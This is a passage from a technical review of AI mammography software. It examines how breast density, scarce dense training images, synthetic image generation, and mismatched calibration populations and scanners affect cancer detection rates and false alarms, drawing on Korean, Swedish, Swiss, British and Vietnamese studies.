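The trend in false alarms depends partly on who graded the density. The radiologists' recall rate nearly doubled from non-dense breasts to category D by their own grades, but stayed between 21% and 23% by the AI's grades. The AI's recall rate also rose more steeply by its own grades than by the radiologists'. Radiologists who find an image hard to read may be more likely both to call the breast dense and to recall the woman. The AI's density and cancer modules share the same underlying network, so they may also make related errors. Researchers who use a detection tool to grade density in its own test may therefore overstate how much density raises the tool's false positive rate.

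Lunit's software had an AUC of 0.87 in non-dense breasts, 0.79 in category C and 0.80 in category D. Each figure equals the average of sensitivity and specificity at the 10% cut-off, which is the AUC of a test that gives only a yes or a no. An AUC calculated from the full range of scores would normally be higher, so these figures are not comparable with the Norwegian and Canadian ones. The gap between 0.80 in Korea and 0.93 in Canada therefore does not show that AI works worse on Korean women.

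The radiologists and the AI both found 79 of the 143 cancers. The radiologists alone found 21, the AI alone found 17, and both missed the remaining 26, or 18%. Those 26 probably include tumours hidden by dense tissue and some that grew after the mammogram.

Some features of the study favour the AI. The women had no earlier digital mammograms at the centre for comparison, and radiologists recall more women at a first screen. When the researchers included later screens, the radiologists' recall rate fell from 22.5% to 11.0%. The study also left out women who had an ultrasound scan at the same visit, which may have removed some cancers that only ultrasound shows. Lunit employs some of the researchers.

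### Results from a randomised trial

All the tests above applied software to old images, so they cannot show what happens when radiologists work with it. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. Gommers and colleagues found that AI support increased sensitivity consistently across breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% with double reading, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). Across all densities, it was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading.

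Sensitivity in the densest breasts was about 9 percentage points below the overall figure with AI and 14 points below it without. AI support seems to have narrowed the gap but not closed it. This is better evidence than the retrospective studies provide, because randomisation should have given the two groups the same density mix and the same risk of cancer.

There were few cancers in extremely dense breasts here too. The published sensitivities and interval cancer rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. If 7% of these were in category D, as in Bergan and colleagues' sample, the groups had about 30 and 25 category D cancers, respectively. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the Swedish women were younger on average. With so few cancers, a difference of 11 points has a margin of error of about 25 points.

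Sensitivity can also rise because screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents few interval cancers. In MASAI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to be noticed before the next screen. The trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and a single screening round.

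### The number of cancers needed

The densest category, D, contains few cancers in every study here that reports a count or allows an estimate. If a tool's true sensitivity were 80% in category B and 70% in category D, researchers would need about 290 cancers in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study by Bergan and colleagues included 63 category D cancers among 99,489 examinations, so a study of the same population would need about 460,000 examinations to reach 290.

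Larsen, Lynge and colleagues (2023) sorted 508,536 Norwegian examinations with 4,070 cancers into Volpara's four density grades for *Mammographic density and interval cancers in mammographic screening*, a study of interval cancers after ordinary screening. Testing detection software on a sample this large could measure sensitivity in the densest breasts to within about 5 percentage points.

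## What happens when training images contain few dense breasts

Cancers in extremely dense breasts are scarce in both training and test data, and a younger group of women with denser breasts does not necessarily have more of them. The Korean cohort had one such cancer for every 1,500 examinations, about the same rate as Bergan and colleagues' Norwegian sample. Cancer is rarer in women in their forties, and the Korean count includes only cancers found within a year.

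### How the common categories dominate training

During training, a formula called the loss function gives the network a penalty for each image, and the penalty grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The training program then adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average penalty. Split by density category, the average is:

average loss = Σ (share of training images in d) × (average loss in d)

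Each density category affects the average training loss in proportion to its share of the images. Suppose 57% of the images are in category B and 5% are in D. An adjustment that lowers the loss in B by 0.01 and raises it in D by 0.05 changes the average by −0.0057 + 0.0025, or −0.0032, so training would make it. If each category made up a quarter of the images, the same adjustment would raise the average by 0.01.

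A large network may be able to fit all four density categories without trading accuracy in one for accuracy in another. It can still fail in dense breasts, because it can memorise 40 tumours in dense tissue without learning to recognise new ones.

Developers can change the mix of density categories by leaving out images from the common ones, though this loses the information in those images. *Toward explainable AI approaches for breast imaging* (2025) describes a density classifier trained on mammograms from the University of Pennsylvania. The team kept all 3,000 images in category D, tried several ratios for the other categories, and got the best validation results with 4,000 images in A, 6,000 in B and 6,000 in C.

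Many developers of detection tools balance their training data by cancer status instead of breast density. The detector in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) trained on equal numbers of positive and negative images in each step. This corrects for the rarity of cancer but doesn't change the mix of breast densities among the cancer cases.

Another option is to change the loss function. The ordinary penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor such as (1 − p)². An image with p = 0.5 then adds about 160 times as much to the loss as one with p = 0.9, compared with 7 times under the ordinary penalty. This gives hard images more influence, and tumours in dense tissue are often hard to detect. But it also gives more influence to images in which the tumour is completely hidden,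 and the network can learn nothing useful from those.

*Re-thinking Mammography Transfer Learning* (2026) found focal loss insufficient for rating density and suspicion on VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset. With a loss function tailored to the dataset, the network reached 84% accuracy for density but an F1 score of only 0.61. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false positives, and researchers usually average it so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The gap between accuracy and F1 suggests the network still rated the rare categories poorly.

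### What the public datasets contain

Zafari and colleagues surveyed 13 public mammography datasets and listed density labels for eight of them. EMBED, from Emory University in Atlanta, is not one of the eight but also has density labels, which researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration used in *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the density mix of images with masses or other findings, because a detector learns what to look for from these images. The Vietnamese figures come from *In-context Cross-Density Adaptation on Noisy Mammogram Abnormalities Detection* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which reports only two density groups.

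| Dataset | Country | Counted | A | B | C | D | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM, Hologic machines | UK | 3,053 mammograms with masses | 11% | 57% | 26% | 5% | 32% |
| INbreast | Portugal | 107 mammograms with masses | 39% | 34% | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| BCDR | Portugal | 199 masses | 37% | 22% | 36% | 5% | 41% |
| EMBED | US | 1,649 images with findings | 7% | 43% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
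| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | 1,680 images with findings | – | – | – | – | 89% |

Zafari and colleagues found that density category B is the most common in CBIS-DDSM, an American collection of scanned film mammograms, and that category C is the most common in the Chinese dataset TOMPEI-CMMD. MIAS, a British film dataset from 1994, contains no images of extremely dense breasts.

Category D is rarer in the OPTIMAM training images than among British women with cancer. By Volpara's density grades, about 10% of the cancers that screening found in Payne and colleagues' cohort were in category D, compared with 5% of the OPTIMAM mammograms with masses. This may be partly because a mass detector can learn only from masses that a radiologist has seen and outlined, and some cancers in dense breasts show up only as specks of calcium or not at all. The masses that radiologists do outline in dense breasts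 are probably the easier ones to see.

Either masking or a shortage of dense training images could make a product less accurate in dense breasts, so its test results cannot show which density mix its developer trained it on. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) tested Lunit's software for three-dimensional mammograms on 163,449 American examinations. The software's AUC was 0.90 in dense breasts, significantly lower than in other groups, and either cause could produce that result.

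### Turning fatty mammograms into dense ones

A group at the University of Barcelona tried to make up for the shortage of dense breast images by generating synthetic ones. Their 2023 study, *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, started with a mass detector that found 95% of masses in category A and 82% in category D. Category D made up only 5% of the detector's training images, but category A made up only 9%, so rarity alone cannot explain the difference. The group attributes part of it to false marks in dense tissue.

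Their remedy used a CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks that learn to translate between two kinds of picture:

1. The researchers collected healthy mammograms from categories A and D. They left out images with tumours because a generator that trains on tumours may learn to draw them where none exist.
2. One generator, G, learned to turn a category A mammogram into one that looks like D. A second, F, learned the reverse. Two other networks learned to tell real images from generated ones, and the generators learned to fool them.
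3. A further penalty kept the translation faithful. No breast exists in both a fatty and a dense version, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare with. Instead, they translated each image x there and back, and penalised the difference between F(G(x)) and x. This penalty had ten times the weight of the penalty for failing to fool the other networks.
4. G then added density to mammograms with masses from categories A, B and C. The masses stayed visible, so the radiologists' original outlines could still serve as labels.
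5. The researchers retrained the detector with one or three generated images for every real one.

Five systems that generate mammograms were trained on images from OPTIMAM, BCDR and the Swedish dataset CSAW. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist then looked at 90 real and 90 generated mammograms and judged which were real. The readers' average AUC was 0.62 for the best system, not far above chance, and 0.95 for the worst. Common faults included distorted nipples, small dark holes and clumps of dense tissue next to the chest muscle. The readers saw images only 532 pixels high, which hid the fine artefacts typical of generated pictures. The detector worked at a higher resolution, so it may have picked up those artefacts.

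The table shows the effect on 120 British mammograms in category D. Scores are the area under the curve of sensitivity against false marks per image, up to one per image, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Real training images | Real images only | With the best generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Large British set, none in D | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Large British set, including 41 in D | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Small Portuguese set, none in D | 42.6% | 45.4% |
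| Small Portuguese set, including 8 in D | 44.6% | 48.8% |

With the large training set, both gains could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.23). The gains with the small set were larger, but the detector still performed poorly. The table also overstates the method's benefit, because it shows the best of several kinds of generated image, chosen by their results on the test images. A mixture of generated images from all the systems lowered the score to 39.7% (last row).

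The p-values may not be reliable evidence for these gains, because the significance test allowed up to ten false marks per image while the scores allowed only one. In one comparison, the score fell by 0.09 points, with a p-value of 0.006.

The large British detector also improved on INbreast, by up to 4.2 points. Only 7% of those mammograms are in category D, so most of that gain must have come from less dense breasts. The generated images that worked best on this test imitated BCDR, which used the same make of scanner as INbreast. The detector may have learned more from them about the scanner's images than about density.

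Adding 41 real mammograms of extremely dense breasts (category D) to the large training set, which had none, raised the detector's score by only 0.9 points, well within the uncertainty of the results.

### Density compared with mass size, age and malignancy

The same group had already compared density with other possible causes of failure. In 2022, Garrucho and colleagues trained eight types of detector on 2,864 OPTIMAM mammograms from Hologic machines. They tested the detectors on OPTIMAM images from Siemens, GE and Philips machines, and on the INbreast and BCDR datasets. Matching the brightness scale of the images raised the best detector's average score from 0.79 to 0.86, and two further changes to its training raised the score to 0.88.

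The table shows this improved detector's sensitivity by type of mass and group of women, for the home dataset and two of the others.

| | Hologic (home) | Philips | BCDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 98% | 96% | 63% |
| Category B | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| Category C | 91% | 88% | 64% |
| Category D | 100% | 71% | 78% |
| Masses under 5 mm | 33% | – | 28% |
| Masses of 5–10 mm | 95% | 86% | 54% |
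| Masses of 15–20 mm | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Benign masses | 90% | – | 56% |
| Malignant masses | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| Women under 50 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Women aged 60–70 | 95% | 91% | 61% |

Mass size affected detection most. Masses under 5 mm made up less than 1% of the training dataset but 15% of BCDR, where the detector missed most of them. Benign masses were also much more common in BCDR, but the detector found every benign mass in INbreast, so benign masses are not necessarily hard to find. Garrucho and colleagues found no correlation between sensitivity and either age or breast density.

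Their data had too few masses in category D to show a modest effect of density. Only 4% of the home masses were in D, which leaves about 29 in the test set. A model that finds all 29 could still have a true sensitivity of 88%. The Philips set had only a handful. The 2023 study used 120 test mammograms in each density category, so the gap it found between A and D is better evidence.

More training images helped the detector with small masses, which it had seen too few of. After the researchers retrained it on a fifth of the BCDR images, about 38 mammograms, it found most of the small masses it had missed. Its BCDR score rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its scores on several other datasets fell slightly. Many of the missed masses contained specks of calcium, a type that the researchers think was absent from the original training set. The detector may also have improved partly because it adjusted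 to the hospital's images. In the 2023 study, adding a similar number of category D images had almost no effect.

### Training on dense breasts and testing on fatty ones

Nguyen and colleagues studied the opposite mismatch. Most VinDr-Mammo images show dense breasts, so they trained on 1,499 dense images (density C or D) with labelled findings and tested on fatty ones (A or B). Only 181 fatty images had findings. They used about 109 of these in training without their labels and kept about 72 for testing.

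The researchers used two techniques to bring the groups closer together. The first altered the dense images. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with a strength and a position. The researchers replaced the strengths of the broadest waves in each dense image with those from a fatty image, which changes the overall brightness pattern but leaves the outlines in place. They then increased the local contrast and removed the background.

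The second technique added a network during training to predict from the detector's internal signals whether an image showed a dense or fatty breast. The detector learned to produce signals that did not reveal breast density. The method also searched for findings that the annotators might have missed.

The results are average precision, which is high when a detector's most confident marks are correct and it misses few findings.

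| | Masses | Calcifications | Asymmetries | Lymph nodes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary detector | 69.8% | 21.8% | 46.2% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Adapted training | 66.9% | 30.3% | 44.5% | 76.4% | 54.5% |
| Adapted training and altered images | 71.4% | 38.4% | 33.8% | 90.0% | 58.0% |

The mean rose by 8.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from calcifications and lymph nodes. Results for masses, the finding that dense tissue most often hides, barely improved, and results for asymmetries got worse. With about 72 test images spread over four kinds of finding, a few cases could change these figures a lot. The experiment also provides no evidence about moving a model from fatty to dense breasts, where masking is more common.

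Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the Fourier step can include the black background in its calculation and leave distortions inside the breast, even after a mask has cleaned the background. In their tests on density grading, it helped less consistently than histogram matching.

Other researchers have designed detectors for dense breasts from the start. *Exemplar Med-DETR* (2025) describes a detector that learns in stages by contrasting lesions with normal tissue. It reports gains on Vietnamese mammograms and also tests the detector on Chinese ones. *Visualizing the Invisible* (2026) describes a system that recolours mammograms to make hidden findings easier to see. The system was trained mainly on VinDr-Mammo, and its tests included 1,165 patients at three Chinese hospitals. In a separate reading study, the coloured images improved radiologists' accuracy and agreement.

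### Would more dense images close the gap?

Adding images of dense breasts would probably help a detector trained on little data, but it is unlikely to close the performance gap between dense and fatty breasts, because dense tissue can hide tumors. The clearest evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers can choose the mix of breast densities.

Wiedeman and colleagues built digital breasts, grew tumours in them and simulated the X-rays. Their training set had 900 images with masses in each of categories A and B, and 600 in each of C and D. Category D therefore made up 20% of the images with masses, about four times its share in OPTIMAM. Detection still worsened as density rose. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) found the same trend in an earlier simulation from the same agency, reported in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset*, which used 200 training images for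 every combination of breast density, X-ray dose, mass size and mass density.

Both simulations left 9 mm masses out of the two densest categories because the digital breasts in those categories were too small to hold them. Larger masses are easier to find, so their absence may explain part of the drop in detection as density rises. Some simulated masses also had the same density as glandular tissue, so they would barely show in dense breasts no matter how many examples the network was trained on.

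Wiedeman and colleagues also found that adding simulated images to 800 real ones from EMBED improved detection, particularly in scattered (B) and extremely dense (D) breasts. This suggests that masking does not account for the whole gap when real training data are limited. The evidence is tentative, though, because the test set held only 31 images with findings in category D and the results varied a great deal between runs.

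Work outside mammography also shows that increasing a group's share of the training data does not always improve accuracy for that group. *Representation Matters* (2021) called the representation of groups in training data fundamental to models that work for everyone. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the effect of representation on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits. They kept the number of training examples fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The share of older patients made no difference to accuracy on their chest X-rays. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the training set included none of them.

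How differently the network represented the groups internally was a better predictor of whether a group would benefit from a changed training mix. Neither the group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it predicted this. Alloula and colleagues proved a limited version of the result, showing that if a network represents two groups with the same diagnosis in nearly the same way, retraining its last layer on a different mix of the groups can change its accuracy on each only slightly.

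Networks can easily tell dense breasts from fatty ones, so a detector may represent them differently. If it does, the proof neither rules out nor guarantees a large benefit from training on more images of dense breasts.

The same design could settle the question for mammograms. Researchers would train detectors on equally large sets of real images with different shares in category D, then test them all on the same dense breasts. The Barcelona group could not have done this with OPTIMAM's Hologic images, because only 161 of the mammograms with masses were in category D, and 120 of those went into the test set.

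## Setting and checking the cut-off for a new population

A clinic that buys a detection tool usually can't retrain it, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Whoever does so needs a calibration population, and its mix of breast densities may differ from that of the clinic's patients.

### How a cut-off is chosen

The developer or clinic first runs the tool on the mammograms of women whose outcomes are known. To get a false positive rate of 5%, they set the cut-off at the score that 5% of the women without cancer exceed. To get a sensitivity of 80%, they set it at the score that 80% of the women with cancer exceed. The cut-off determines both rates, so they have to choose which one to target.

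Many studies match the software to radiologists, for example by choosing the cut-off at which it finds as many cancers per 1,000 women as two human readers do. Others choose the cut-off that gives the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Swiss screening programme. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, a point of sensitivity means 0.6 more cancers found and a point of specificity means 99 fewer false alarms, so the index still rises if finding one more cancer adds up to about 166 false alarms. The Swiss cut-offs flagged between 12.7% and 18.6% of mammograms, whereas the programme's radiologists recalled 3.1% of the women.

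A programme can also set its cut-off by workload, flagging a fixed share of mammograms. This selects the same number of women per 1,000 at any clinic, however the scores are distributed, but does not guarantee the same sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) reports that the 2% of mammograms with the highest AI scores contained half of all the cancers that screening found in a Californian registry.

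When software clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them, the cut-off is at the low end of the scale and the main risk is a missed cancer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses 114,229 American mammograms to weigh the reduction in reading work against that risk at different cut-offs.

### A Swedish simulation of mismatched calibration

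In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of calibrating AI on a different population from the one a programme screens. They used VAI.B, a Swedish platform that holds mammograms from three regions, to test three commercial products: Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel MammoScreen. The paper reports their results under the labels AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3.

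The study's case-control set contained 7,790 examinations of women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within three years and 38,509 of women who were not. Its cohort contained every screening examination from 2017, of which 867 preceded a cancer and 40,022 did not. Lunit's software placed 14.2% of the cohort's cancer-free examinations in density category A, 51.4% in B, 31.6% in C and 2.8% in D. The machines came from GE and Philips.

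The simulation worked in five steps:

1. Keep only part of the case-control set, such as the women in categories A and B.
2. Scale up the number of healthy examinations until cancer is about as rare as in ordinary screening.
3. Find the cut-off at which the software detects as many cancers per 1,000 as the two radiologists did.
4. Apply that cut-off to the full dataset.
5. Compare the result with the one from a cut-off chosen on the full dataset.

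The table shows how much each restricted calibration population changed the cancer detection rate and the false positive rate in the full dataset.

| Categories used to set the cut-off | Change in cancers detected (AI-1, AI-2, AI-3) | Change in false positive rate (AI-1, AI-2, AI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +6.9%, +3.3%, +1.1% | +35.7%, +14.2%, +4.0% |
| C and D | +8.3%, +14.1%, +15.8% | +44.3%, +72.1%, +80.4% |
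| A, B and C | +6.8%, +6.2%, +6.2% | +35.1%, +26.9%, +28.0% |

### Why both one-sided choices raised both rates

Masking would produce the result seen for C and D. Cancers in dense breasts tend to get lower scores relative to healthy tissue, so the software needs a lower cut-off to find a given share of them. That cut-off flags more women, both with and without cancer, when it is applied to everyone. By the same reasoning, calibration on A and B should give a higher cut-off, with fewer cancers detected and fewer false alarms. Instead, the rates of cancer detection and false alarms both rose for all three products.

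The scaling in step 2 explains the puzzle. Every calibration had to reach the same target of 4.08 cancers detected per 1,000 examinations. After scaling, the full dataset had about 7.5 cancers per 1,000, so the software needed a sensitivity of 54% to reach the target. Each restricted dataset had only 7.0 per 1,000, so the software needed 58%. A higher sensitivity requires a lower cut-off, regardless of breast density. Calibrating on a restricted dataset with the same density mix as the full one would therefore still have raised the number of cancers detected by about 7.5%.

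Comparing each restricted cut-off with one that has 58% sensitivity in the full dataset removes this effect. The figures below are estimates from the study's counts, and the false-positive figures are interpolated between the cut-offs the study reports.

| Categories used to set the cut-off | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1% to −6% | −2% to −23% |
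| C and D | +1% to +8% | +4% to +34% |
| A, B and C | about −1% | −3% to −6% |

As masking predicts, a cut-off from women with fatty breasts now misses cancers in the wider population, and a cut-off from women with dense breasts causes false alarms. Leaving out category D hardly matters, because so few Swedish women are in it. Schurz and colleagues attribute the 6% to 7% rise in detection after leaving out D to a shift in the score distribution, but the scaling explains it better.

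A difference of about 7% in the cancer rate raised the false positive rate by 34% to 39%, because the software has to flag many more healthy women to find each additional cancer. A programme that matches a cancer detection rate therefore has to know its own cancer rate well. For example, a target of 4.8 cancers detected per 1,000 women means a sensitivity of 80% in a country where 6 per 1,000 have cancer. In a programme where 5 per 1,000 have cancer, the same target means a sensitivity of 96%, and the cut-off would have to drop far enough to flag a large share of healthy women. A target for sensitivity or the false positive rate avoids this problem.

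### Scanner and age mismatches

Scanners distorted the results much more than density did. The scaling problem does not affect the scanner comparison, because each machine's own calibration also required a sensitivity of 58%.

| Mismatch | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off from Philips images, used on GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Cut-off from GE images, used on Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
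| Cut-off from women aged 40–49, used on all ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Cut-off from women aged 70–74, used on all ages | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |

Applying the cut-off from GE images to Philips images raised AI-1's false positive rate from about 4% to 23% and its sensitivity from 58% to 78%. Density, age and cancer rates were similar across the three regions, and Schurz and colleagues conclude that the women's characteristics were not the main cause.

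The age figures include the scaling effect. With that effect removed, the cut-off set on women in their forties raises detection by about 11% to 27%, and the cut-off set on women aged 70 to 74 lowers it by 9% to 15%. Both changes are larger than those from density alone. Younger women have denser breasts, but the calibration on C and D suggests that density accounts for only part of the age effect.

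Combining cancers and healthy examinations from different periods can also skew a calibration set. When Schurz and colleagues combined recent cancers with healthy examinations from earlier years, the resulting cut-off raised detection by 17% to 19% and false positives by 87% to 130%. The two periods had different machine models and software versions, so the difference in scores between cancers and healthy examinations partly reflected the equipment.

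The simulation covers three products, two makes of machine and one country that screens every two years. It does not cover ethnicity. Its calibration sets were also more extreme than most real ones, since no developer would use only women with dense breasts. A real set would more likely contain all four density categories in the wrong proportions.

### Reweighting by density

Reweighting corrects the proportions of density groups in a calibration set without new images, as it does in a training set. Each woman's weight is her density group's share of the target population divided by its share of the calibration set.

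Take the Swedish cohort, in which 34.4% of women without cancer had dense breasts, and a target population with 81%, as in the Korean cohort by its software's grades. The weights are:

- dense: 0.81 / 0.344 = 2.35
- not dense: 0.19 / 0.656 = 0.29

The clinic then recalculates the false positive rate at each possible cut-off, counting each dense examination 2.35 times and each non-dense one 0.29 times. Suppose the tool's false positive rate is 4% in non-dense breasts and 8% in dense ones, as in the earlier mixture-formula example, and that a stricter cut-off lowers these rates to 2.9% and 6.0%.

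| | Not dense | Dense | Swedish mix | 81% dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Stricter cut-off | 2.9% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

A clinic that wants a false positive rate of 5.4% in the denser population should choose the stricter cut-off, even though that cut-off gives a rate of only 4.0% among the Swedish women.

Weighting costs precision, because a few women now carry much of the total. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted women who would give the same precision, and its share of the real sample is

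(average weight)² / (average of the squared weights) = 1 / (0.344 × 2.35² + 0.656 × 0.29²) = 0.51.

The 40,022 cancer-free examinations therefore have an effective sample size of about 20,400, which is still plenty for estimating a false positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on the 867 cancers, which need their own weights. About 38% of the women with cancer in the Swedish cohort had dense breasts. If 81% of the women with cancer in the target population did, the effective number of cancers would be about 480. The true target share is probably higher than 81%, since dense breasts are more common among women with cancer.

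Two density groups may be too few. The same software put 18.5% of the Korean women in category D, compared with 2.8% of the Swedish women. Using three groups for weighting (D, C, and A and B combined) gives each woman in D a weight of 6.6 and reduces the effective sample size to 40% of the original. The Swedish cohort has 22 cancers in category D. If the software found 15 of them, its sensitivity there could be anywhere from 45% to 86%, and the large weight would carry that uncertainty into the overall figure. Keeping C and D together avoids the large weights but assumes that dense women in the two populations are alike, which is false if a far larger share of the Korean ones are in D.

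Reweighting also assumes that, within each density category, scores are distributed the same way in both populations, both for women with cancer and for women without it. A different scanner breaks this assumption, and the Swedish results show that the resulting error can be much larger than the correction. A different mix of cancers also breaks it. Where few women have been screened before, tumours are likely to be larger and easier to see, so the reweighted sensitivity would be too low. The two sites must also grade density comparably.

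A clinic can test part of this assumption before it knows any outcomes. It can use the reweighted set to predict what share of the new mammograms the software should flag. If the prediction is 7% and the software flags 15%, something other than the density mix has changed.

### Separate cut-offs for dense breasts

Schurz and colleagues suggest that future research could try a different cut-off for category D. If a clinic set a separate cut-off for each density category so that all had the same false positive rate, a change in the density mix would not change the overall false positive rate. But this would lower sensitivity in dense breasts. In the running example, the tool finds 90% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 75% in dense ones. With a false positive rate of 5.4% in both groups, it would find about 92% and 68%, if scores follow bell curves of equal width.

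Equalising sensitivity would send many more healthy women with dense breasts for further tests. Separate cut-offs also depend on a density grade that can change from one screen to the next, so a woman near the boundary between two grades could be flagged one year and cleared the next with the same score.

### Recalibrating on local data

Using local images to set the cut-off removes most of the guesswork, because they come from the women and scanners the software will be used with. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), Google and several British hospitals set a separate cut-off for each of five screening services, using older mammograms from that service. They then ran the software live at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, without its results affecting any woman's care.

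Both cut-offs were too low. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team raised the cut-offs, aiming for the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. The software then flagged 6.7% at the first service, two points above the reader's 4.7%. At the second, it still flagged 10.0%, compared with the reader's 4.7%.

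The software still ranked women as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the old and the new data, so the problem was only with the cut-off. The calibration images dated from around 2016, and Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines as one cause of the problem. In the older data, the software had already flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those on an older one.

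The Swiss study shows that recalibration sometimes isn't enough. Blum and colleagues ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from three machines. They compared a common cut-off of 23, on a scale of 0 to 100, with a separate cut-off for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Machine's own cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged, common cut-off | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
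| Flagged, own cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity, common cut-off | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity, own cut-off | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity, radiologists | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Separate cut-offs reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and found two more of the cancers that screening had detected. On Philips images, however, the software still found only 27 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists found 33. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software had seen too few Philips images in training. Density does not explain the difference between machines, since Philips scores averaged about 10 points lower even after adjusting for density and age.

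Images from the Philips machine scored low in Switzerland but apparently high in Sweden, where the cut-off from GE images flagged far too many women on Philips images. The direction of a scanner's effect therefore depends on the software, and a clinic cannot use a correction made for another product. The Swiss figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the study chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms.

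### How much local data a clinic needs

About 1,800 women without cancer are enough to measure a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Measuring sensitivity takes far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing it with human readers' sensitivity to within five points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each subgroup, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the rate in their data, 8 such cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Their lower estimate fits the data better if it counts every cancer found in the 39 months after the screen.

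At the Swedish cohort's rate, collecting 150 to 200 cancers in category D would take 280,000 to 370,000 examinations. Few clinics could collect that many, so most would have to use evidence on the densest breasts from elsewhere.

Clinics can avoid processing every healthy woman's images when they set or check a cut-off. Schurz and colleagues compared the full 2017 cohort with a smaller set that kept all the cancers but only five healthy examinations per cancer. After scaling, the 5,201 examinations in the smaller set gave nearly the same accuracy figures for the radiologists as the 40,889 in the full cohort.

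Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. With the false positive rate held at 7%, the Swedish radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers found within one year of the screen, 73% within two years and 54% within three. Short follow-up favours the radiologists, as in British Columbia. A clinic that used the one-year figure as its target would have to set the software's cut-off very low to match it.

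Hospitals may not want to send images to a vendor, and vendors may not want to hand over their software. *VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) describes the VAI.B platform, which was designed to address both concerns. Hospitals replace names with codes and upload the images to a private cloud where the vendors' systems are installed. This keeps the images from the vendors and the software code from the hospitals.

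*TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact statistical upper bound on the cancer rate among women whose mammograms software clears without a human reader. A new site can recalculate this bound from its own data. The researchers trained a model on mammograms from the United States and Australia and tested it on 5,997 Canadian examinations, 149 of them with cancer. The model could clear 12.95% of the examinations, or about 780, while keeping at least 98% of the cancers for human review.

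With 149 cancers, that target allows at most two among the cleared examinations. Two cancers in 780 cleared examinations is a rate of 0.26%, but the 99% upper bound is about 1.1%. That is higher than the 0.6% rate among all women in the running example of 10,000, so the bound is of little use for judging ordinary screening. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared women has cancer, a clinic would need about 4,600 cleared examinations with no cancer among them.

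### Detecting a difference in density

Detecting a difference in density takes far fewer examinations than detecting a loss of accuracy. If 34% of women at one site and 44% at another have dense breasts, about 370 examinations from each site would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that both sites use the same grading software and matching scanners.

Some methods look for differences between datasets without anyone choosing in advance what to measure. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, trained a neural network to tell which of two sets of mammograms an image came from. The network had to base its answer on a few typical image patches, called prototypes, which a person can inspect. Each set held about 49,000 mammograms from the American EMBED collection. Both included images from the second density category, and the rest came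 from the third category in one set and the first in the other.

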